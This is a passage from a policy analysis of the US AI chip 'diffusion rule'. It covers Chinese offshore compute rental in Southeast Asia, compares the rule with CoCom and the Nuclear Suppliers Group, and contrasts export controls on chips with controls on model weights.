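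The extra control would have made it harder for honest buyers to get chips. A university in Kuala Lumpur could have bought a few hundred chips after signing a certificate, a modest burden. A growing cloud company would have needed a licence for its next large order, from an agency that ChinaTalk describes as remarkably slow. The country limit would have treated a company with a perfect record like any other applicant. It would also have applied equally in Poland and Malaysia, although the largest known diversion cases ran through Southeast Asia.

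### Renting chips in Southeast Asia

A Chinese company can train a model on chips in another country without smuggling them. Most customers connect to the chips over the internet. In March 2025, however, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to build models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Fortune (2025).

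Offshore training by Chinese companies grew after April 2025, when the United States restricted the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore* (Jacobs) cites a Financial Times report that both companies were training their latest language models in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia, in data centres owned by non-Chinese companies. DeepSeek was an exception because it had bought many Nvidia chips before the bans. Carnegie Endowment (2026) likewise concluded that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have relied mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia for their most advanced models.

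Estimates of the total are fairly close to each other:

- ChinaTalk puts rented chips at about a fifth of China's AI computing power in November 2026. Among clusters large enough to train the most advanced models, their share is about a third, or 1.2 million H100-equivalents.
- IFP expected the share to rise from 24% at the end of 2026 to 31% a year later. It placed three-quarters of the foreign data centres in Southeast Asia, according to iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026).
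- People in the Malaysian industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 GW of data centre capacity serves the Chinese market.

The figures are less certain than this agreement suggests. Cloud companies rarely name their customers, and Malaysia does not make data centres disclose them. ChinaTalk put the share at more than a third in April 2026, before it changed its model. But Chinese developers' difficulties since November support the general picture. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that, according to a person familiar with Moonshot's operations, the gap between the company's major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all its foreign computing power.

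#### How much renting would the rule have prevented?

The diffusion rule's ban on chip rentals by approved data centre companies covered only the training of closed models with 10^26 or more operations. Chinese customers could still have rented the same chips to train smaller models or run finished ones. Jacobs therefore overstates the rule when he writes that it would have treated renting restricted chips to Chinese customers as a violation.

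The ban probably did not cover open models either, because the control applied only to closed weights. Alibaba and Moonshot have published the weights of many of their models. An approved company in Johor could apparently have trained a very large model for Alibaba if Alibaba planned to publish its weights. ByteDance keeps its best models closed, so the ban would have affected it more.

The rule could have mattered for the largest projects. In early November 2026, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after US officials expressed concern. If those chips were H100s running at 40% of their peak speed, they would perform 10^26 operations in about a month. Under the rule, Oracle would have needed BIS's permission to let Tencent train a closed model with that many operations, but Tencent could have used the chips for almost anything else.

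Data centre companies without approval had fewer obligations. A Malaysian company that bought 5,000 H100s under an ordinary licence could have rented them to a Chinese developer unless BIS had added a licence condition forbidding it. BIS already had the power to restrict cloud services in this way, as the Carnegie Endowment notes, but had not historically used it.

The limits on quantity would probably have done more than the ban on training. Johor could not have grown as fast as it did in 2026 unless BIS had approved several large chip owners there. BIS would have seen their customer lists before deciding and could have turned down companies that mainly served China. Nvidia's own rules already limited Chinese customers to 49% of its cloud partners' services, and BIS could have set a stricter limit. The diffusion rule's effect on renting would therefore have depended on how strictly BIS used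 its discretion.

Even modest success could have helped the United States. ChinaTalk's model of the November 2026 rule suggests that stopping each additional tenth of China's rented computing power would delay China's access to frontier-scale computing power by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028. The figure is illustrative and measures computing power, not the quality of Chinese AI models. Chinese developers can partly make up for having fewer chips by training their models on the answers of stronger American ones.

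Some of the demand would have moved to the first tier. A Japanese data centre could have rented its chips to a Chinese company for anything except training a controlled model. Chinese companies could also rent chips in the United States. The Carnegie Endowment thinks they prefer to rent in other countries because Washington can gather intelligence more easily at home. If the limits had pushed them from Johor to Virginia, they would have kept their access but lost some secrecy, and BIS might have considered that an improvement.

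Malaysian companies would have lost business either way. After the November 2026 scandal over Megaspeed, YTL Power, whose data centre arm is one of Nvidia's Malaysian partners, lost an eighth of its market value within days as investors tried to work out how much it depended on Megaspeed. After the remote-access rule took effect, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to pause server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, which also affected customers with no Chinese tenants.

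The diffusion rule would have burdened an even wider range of buyers. A data centre in Johor that served only Malaysian hospitals would have drawn on the same 50,000 chips as one that served ByteDance, and an Indian company with no Chinese customers would have faced the same limit.

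## How does the rule compare with earlier supplier-led control regimes?

Supplier countries had been restricting exports together for decades before the diffusion rule. From 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies kept advanced technology from the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) has set common terms for nuclear exports since the 1970s. Neither group was founded on a treaty or needed the buyers' consent, but the suppliers in each first had to agree with each other.

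### CoCom

Britain and France led the talks that produced CoCom in 1949, when both governments were worried about Soviet progress toward an atomic bomb. US officials wanted them to lead because they thought other European countries would then be more likely to join, according to *Export Controls—International Coordination* (Casey, 2023), a report for the US Congress. By January 1950, nine countries had agreed on lists of goods to control. Membership eventually reached 17: every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia.

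Officials met regularly in Paris to revise the lists. Every change needed consensus, and each government then put the lists into its own law. A member that wanted to sell certain highly controlled goods to the Soviet bloc needed the consent of all the others, so any member could veto a sale. The other members noticed that the United States used its veto most often and also asked for the most exceptions.

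In return, each CoCom member knew what the others would refuse to sell, so it had less reason to fear that a neighbour's companies would take the orders its own had turned down. The members also kept CoCom secret until 1953 and never published its lists, which protected European governments from criticism at home and retaliation from Moscow.

The allies still argued constantly about how much to control. Washington often wanted to hold back the whole Soviet economy, while the Europeans wanted to restrict only goods with a clear military use. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) reports that exceptions to the controls grew to thousands a year during the détente of the 1970s. The worst dispute followed Poland's declaration of martial law in 1981. The United States extended its sanctions to European companies that were helping to build a Soviet gas pipeline, and European governments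 told the companies to fulfil their contracts anyway.

#### The Toshiba-Kongsberg sales

In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company majority-owned by Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines. Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian manufacturer, supplied the computers and software to control them. A Leningrad shipyard used the machines to make quieter submarine propellers, and NATO found the submarines much harder to track. Toshiba had refused earlier Soviet requests, but Lind and Mastanduno write that it reconsidered after learning that French companies were selling similar machines in breach of CoCom's rules.

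CoCom had no formal means of enforcement and may have learned of the Toshiba-Kongsberg sales by luck. King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case* gives conflicting accounts. In one, a trading company employee tried to blackmail his colleagues over the sales and eventually contacted CoCom.

Washington reacted fiercely, and on 1 July 1987 nine members of Congress smashed Toshiba stereos with sledgehammers on the Capitol lawn (Bown 2023). Japan and Norway, whose penalties for illegal exports had been weak, strengthened their laws, according to the State Department's *Department of State Position Papers on Mandatory Trade Sanctions* (1987). CoCom's members agreed to shorten the control list and enforce it more strictly, hoping to dissuade Congress from imposing sanctions, according to a 1988 news report reproduced in Tech Insider's *West Tightens Technology-Export Rules But Shortens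 List of Controlled Products*.

Congress passed sanctions anyway. The statute (GovInfo) required penalties lasting two to five years for foreign companies that broke their own country's CoCom-based rules and thereby greatly improved Soviet bloc capabilities in fields such as submarine warfare. The resulting presidential order (reproduced by CustomsMobile) banned most imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years. It also barred federal agencies from buying from either company or its parent.

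The United States was therefore punishing these companies for breaking Japanese and Norwegian controls. Under the diffusion rule, a Japanese company that passed H100s on to China without permission would have broken a US regulation, so BIS would not have had to wait for Tokyo to write or enforce a similar rule. But CoCom's approach had a slower advantage. Nearly three years after the scandal, the National Academies described Japan as committed to a far more rigorous system of its own, run by Japanese officials.

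#### Did CoCom work?

ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* concludes of CoCom that "for all intents and purposes, it worked", despite constant complaints at the time. Lind and Mastanduno are more doubtful. They accept that it probably delayed the Soviet military but think the Soviet economy's inability to absorb and spread new technology mattered more.

The surviving estimates of the US lead fit either view. In 1978 the official who had directed the Defense Department's export control work credited the controls with contributing to a US lead of two to five years in electronics. The department later calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 in about a decade. Both estimates came from people with an interest in strong controls, and neither separates CoCom's effect from that of Soviet central planning. They are better evidence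 that the controls delayed Soviet progress than that they prevented the Soviets from getting the technology.

CoCom lost its target when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Its members agreed in 1993 to dissolve it, and it closed on 31 March 1994.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, which began in 1996, maintains the main multilateral list of dual-use goods. It has 42 members, including Russia, and does not target any particular country. Members must share information about certain exports, but each decides for itself what to export. Lind and Mastanduno report that Russia has obstructed updates to the list, and the United States has pursued its chip controls on China outside the arrangement.

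### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) was formed in response to India's test of a nuclear device on 18 May 1974. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied, with heavy water from the United States, on India's promise to use it for peaceful purposes. India called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. The suppliers had no inspection system at the reactor that could have detected the diversion.

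Seven suppliers, including the Soviet Union, started meeting in London the following year. They agreed on a "trigger list" of nuclear items that they would export only if the buyer accepted safeguards, meaning inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The buyer declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check its records against their own measurements and use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits.

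At first the safeguards had to cover only the imported items and the material produced with them, so a country could import an inspected reactor and build an uninspected one nearby. In 1992, after inspectors had uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme, the group began requiring full-scope safeguards. A buyer without recognised nuclear-weapon status had to open all its nuclear material to inspection, including what it had produced itself.

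This condition gave outsiders a fairly clear way to earn access without joining the NSG or allying with a supplier. Most had already accepted it by joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Suppliers could still refuse a sale, but the main condition was public and was the same for Brazil as for Belgium.

#### The exemption for India

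India never joined the NPT and would not open its military plants to inspection, so the 1992 condition excluded it from most nuclear trade. The United States wanted closer relations with India and asked the NSG for an exemption. India agreed to separate its civil and military facilities, put the civil ones under IAEA safeguards and maintain its voluntary halt to nuclear testing. Several smaller members, including Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, resisted, but the group approved the exemption by consensus in September 2008.

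Supporters argued that the deal put more Indian reactors under inspection than continued exclusion would have. Critics replied that it rewarded a country for staying outside the NPT and showed others that a powerful enough buyer could negotiate its own terms. China later supplied more reactors to Pakistan, which had no exemption. China argued that an agreement from before it joined the NSG covered them, but other members disputed this.

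The United States made a similar exception in July 2026, when it gave the United Arab Emirates better access to chips. Both times, it relaxed a general condition for a country it wanted as a partner. In 2008 it had to persuade more than 40 other governments, any of which could have blocked the exemption, but BIS could favour the UAE without asking any other supplier.

#### The A. Q. Khan network

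Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, worked in the 1970s for a Dutch company that supplied Urenco, a British, Dutch and German uranium enrichment company. He took designs for enrichment centrifuges back to Pakistan and used them in its weapons programme. He later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

Khan's network showed how supply could develop outside the NSG. Pakistan was not a member, and neither was Malaysia, where a factory made centrifuge parts for Libya. In October 2003, the United States and its partners intercepted a ship carrying some of these parts. The network also bought from companies and used middlemen in NSG countries, so weak enforcement inside the group helped it too.

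Libya gave up its weapons programme that December, and its centrifuge equipment could be removed. The designs were harder to contain. The IAEA reported in 2008 that much of the network's sensitive information was in electronic form, which made it easier to spread, and no one could be sure how many copies remained.

### When did supplier control hold?

The two histories suggest five conditions that help suppliers control a technology. The table compares how far each regime met them.

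| Condition | CoCom | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Diffusion rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few suppliers | Mostly met | Met at first, less so as more countries learned to produce nuclear technology | Met for advanced chips |
| No good substitute | Partly met, since the Soviet Union stole or smuggled much of what it lacked | Mostly met until Khan's network offered an alternative | Met for chips in the short term, but not for weights |
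| Agreement among suppliers | Met, with frequent disputes | Met, with disputes over India and Pakistan | Not met |
| A way for outsiders to earn access | Not met for the Soviet bloc | Met through full-scope safeguards, with an exception for India | Partly met |
| Inspection after delivery | Hardly met | Met through the IAEA | Met on paper for approved companies, but not for most small buyers |

#### Suppliers and substitutes

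The diffusion rule's strongest advantage was the small number of suppliers. American companies designed most of the leading AI chips, Taiwanese factories made them, South Korean companies supplied much of the memory, and the Dutch company ASML built the most advanced chipmaking machines. Lind and Mastanduno judge that, in this respect, chip technology is as favourable to supplier control as the technologies CoCom controlled.

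Buyers also had no good alternative in the short term, because Huawei could not make enough chips, but the longer term is less certain. When the United States tightly controlled satellite parts, foreign manufacturers began designing American components out of their products. Lind and Mastanduno report that the US share of the world satellite market fell from 63% in 1998 to 41% in 2005. The controls may not explain the whole fall, but the manufacturers' response shows why a supplier cannot assume that today's lack of substitutes will last.

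#### Agreement among the suppliers

The rule was weakest on agreement among governments. BIS chose the members of the first tier, and their governments did not have to promise anything in return. These governments shared no common control list and could not vote on the limits for other countries or veto exceptions. Some had negotiated their own controls on chipmaking equipment with Washington, but others had done much less. Lind and Mastanduno note that South Korea, a first-tier country, had passed no law of its own to restrict chip sales to China.

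The foreign direct product rule let BIS act without the agreement of other supplier countries, even on chips made in Taiwan with Korean memory and Dutch machines. Park (2026) points out in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* that the effectiveness of such controls still depends on a supply chain spread across several countries. Even when US law makes a sale illegal, foreign officials may have to find the company and stop the shipment.

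Some allies may prefer this arrangement. Casey quotes Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at Commerce, who said that some governments resent US claims over their companies. Others, he said, "love it" because they agree with the policy but lack the legal authority or political support to adopt it. A government can also tell Beijing that Washington made the decision. CoCom's secrecy gave European governments similar cover during the Cold War.

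That argument works better for controls on China than for limits on friendly countries. CoCom's members restricted sales to a common adversary, while the diffusion rule also restricted sales to many of their partners, including four former CoCom members in its second tier (Greece, Luxembourg, Portugal and Turkey). It is hard to see why the Dutch government would have agreed to limit the chips available to Luxembourg, a fellow member of the EU single market and founder of CoCom.

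The United States had recently used the same legal power in a more cooperative way. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, it applied foreign direct product rules to exports to Russia and Belarus but exempted countries that adopted similar controls. Casey counts 37 that committed to do so. Washington could have offered first-tier status on similar terms, though it would have been harder to persuade governments to restrict sales to Poland or India than to Russia after the invasion.

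Lind and Mastanduno warn against trying to build a new CoCom. The Soviet bloc accounted for at most 10% of CoCom members' trade, while China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. A formal group might force these governments to choose sides publicly, and some could refuse. On this view, it was reasonable for the United States to act alone because agreement was hard to get.

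The rule depended on one government. The Trump administration stopped enforcing it with an announcement, and no other government had adopted the country limits in its own law. The United States could also have severely weakened CoCom by leaving, but Japan's controls would have remained in Japanese law until Japan changed them.

#### Access for outsiders

CoCom's purpose was to keep technology from particular countries, so it offered the Soviet bloc little opportunity to earn better treatment. The NSG judged buyers mainly by a condition they could meet. The diffusion rule combined the two approaches. It excluded China and the other third-tier countries by name, while companies in second-tier countries could seek approval and their governments could offer assurances.

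The rule gave outsiders a narrower route than the NSG does. Government assurances could raise a country's chip limit but not move it into the first tier, and BIS kept wide discretion over approvals. Every NSG member treats a country that accepts full-scope safeguards as having met the group's main condition. Under the US rule, a Polish company could have met every published security standard and still been refused.

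The BIS rule let an individual company earn much better access than others in its country, an option the NSG does not offer. This suited a technology that private companies buy and operate, but it gave governments less reason to improve their own controls.

#### Inspection after delivery

CoCom had little control over goods once they reached the Soviet Union. Western exporters supplied some of the equipment for the Kama River truck plant, whose trucks later carried Soviet soldiers into Afghanistan. The exporters had regarded the equipment as civilian, but the plant could serve military customers just as well as civilian ones.

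BIS designed stronger checks for approved data centre companies, with twice-yearly chip counts and a right to inspect. These resemble the IAEA's comparison of declared and measured material. But the inspectors would have worked for the US government, not an international agency, so a host government might have seen them as agents of a commercial competitor. Many smaller buyers would have had to sign a certificate but would have faced no regular inspection, so BIS would have relied on their promises, as Canada had relied on India's.

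### Chips and weights

The same conditions give very different results for chips and model weights, although the diffusion rule covered both. Chips are scarce physical objects that a few companies make in known factories. An inspector can count them, and a buyer has to obtain each one. They also break down and become outdated.

Model weights are stored as files, and even those of a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B fit on a portable drive. Without the output limits BIS wanted, someone could send them over a one-gigabit connection in less than two hours. Copying them costs almost nothing and leaves the original intact. A government can try to find and seize 1,000 missing chips, but it cannot know whether it has found every copy of a company's weights.

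This difference also affects the number of suppliers. A company that receives stolen chips can sell each one only once, but a company that receives weights can copy them for everyone else, so one failure can turn a single supplier into thousands. Khan's centrifuge designs could also be copied and passed on, although a country that obtained them still had to build and operate thousands of precise machines.

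CoCom's members had faced a related problem. In 1976, a Defense Department panel led by J. Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments advised the government to focus export controls on the know-how for designing and making products, because a country with that know-how could make the products itself. US officials then tried to control more know-how, but so many civilian industries used it that the controls spread well beyond military goods.

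Model weights do not fit neatly into Bucy's distinction. They are a finished product, but they can be copied as easily as written know-how, and they take little skill to use. Soviet factories, by contrast, often struggled with the Western equipment they acquired. In one case, plant managers made British exporters rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to explain which way to turn the valve and how many times. A group that stole a model's weights would need suitable software and chips, but it would not have to learn how to train the model.

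Chip controls can only partly limit what a thief does with stolen weights. At one byte per weight, a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would fit in the memory of one server with eight H100s. Under the small-purchase exception, a second-tier buyer could have imported more than 200 such servers a year. A company that wanted to serve millions of customers would need far more. The chip limits would therefore have restricted a commercial rival much more than the kind of terrorist group that BIS had cited to justify controlling weights.

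Stolen weights give their owner less of an advantage over competitors as better models appear. But a model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon remains dangerous even after newer models surpass it.

### Is the nuclear comparison a good one?

*Unstable Diffusion*, a trade-press column in The Next Platform, defended the rule by arguing that the United States did not sell uranium to the Soviet Union during the Cold War, so chip companies' outrage was "a bit much". This argument supports the controls on China better than those on the second tier, because suppliers sold reactors and fuel to many countries that were neither close allies nor enemies, usually in exchange for inspections. The column also predicted that China would develop its own AI, as it had its own nuclear missiles, and that the controls would only buy time.

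*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes a more developed case, comparing advanced AI chips to fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in a bomb. Both are physical inputs that a terrorist group or hostile state would struggle to produce itself, so governments can track them and try to stop smuggling. The paper instead treats model weights as information that developers must protect from theft.

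In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reject nonproliferation as a general approach to AI. They argue that the knowledge needed to build powerful models is already widespread and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability keeps falling, so a government would have to police more and more people to keep that ability scarce. They also think concentrating AI in a few companies makes society more vulnerable if one of them fails. They would rather strengthen defences against misuse.

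The nuclear comparison is most useful for large clusters of chips. Like an enrichment plant, a cluster big enough to train a frontier model needs scarce equipment and a lot of electricity, so it is hard to hide and possible to inspect. But far more people have legitimate uses for AI chips than for enriched uranium, and inspectors would have to track millions of chips. The IAEA can also use a fairly stable estimate of how much material a bomb requires, about 8 kilograms of plutonium, while the number of chips needed to match a given model keeps falling as training methods improve.

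Model weights are more like a weapon design, which inspectors cannot count. Even this comparison understates the problem, because a country with a bomb design still needs plutonium, while anyone who obtains a model's weights can run it on chips already in ordinary data centres around the world.
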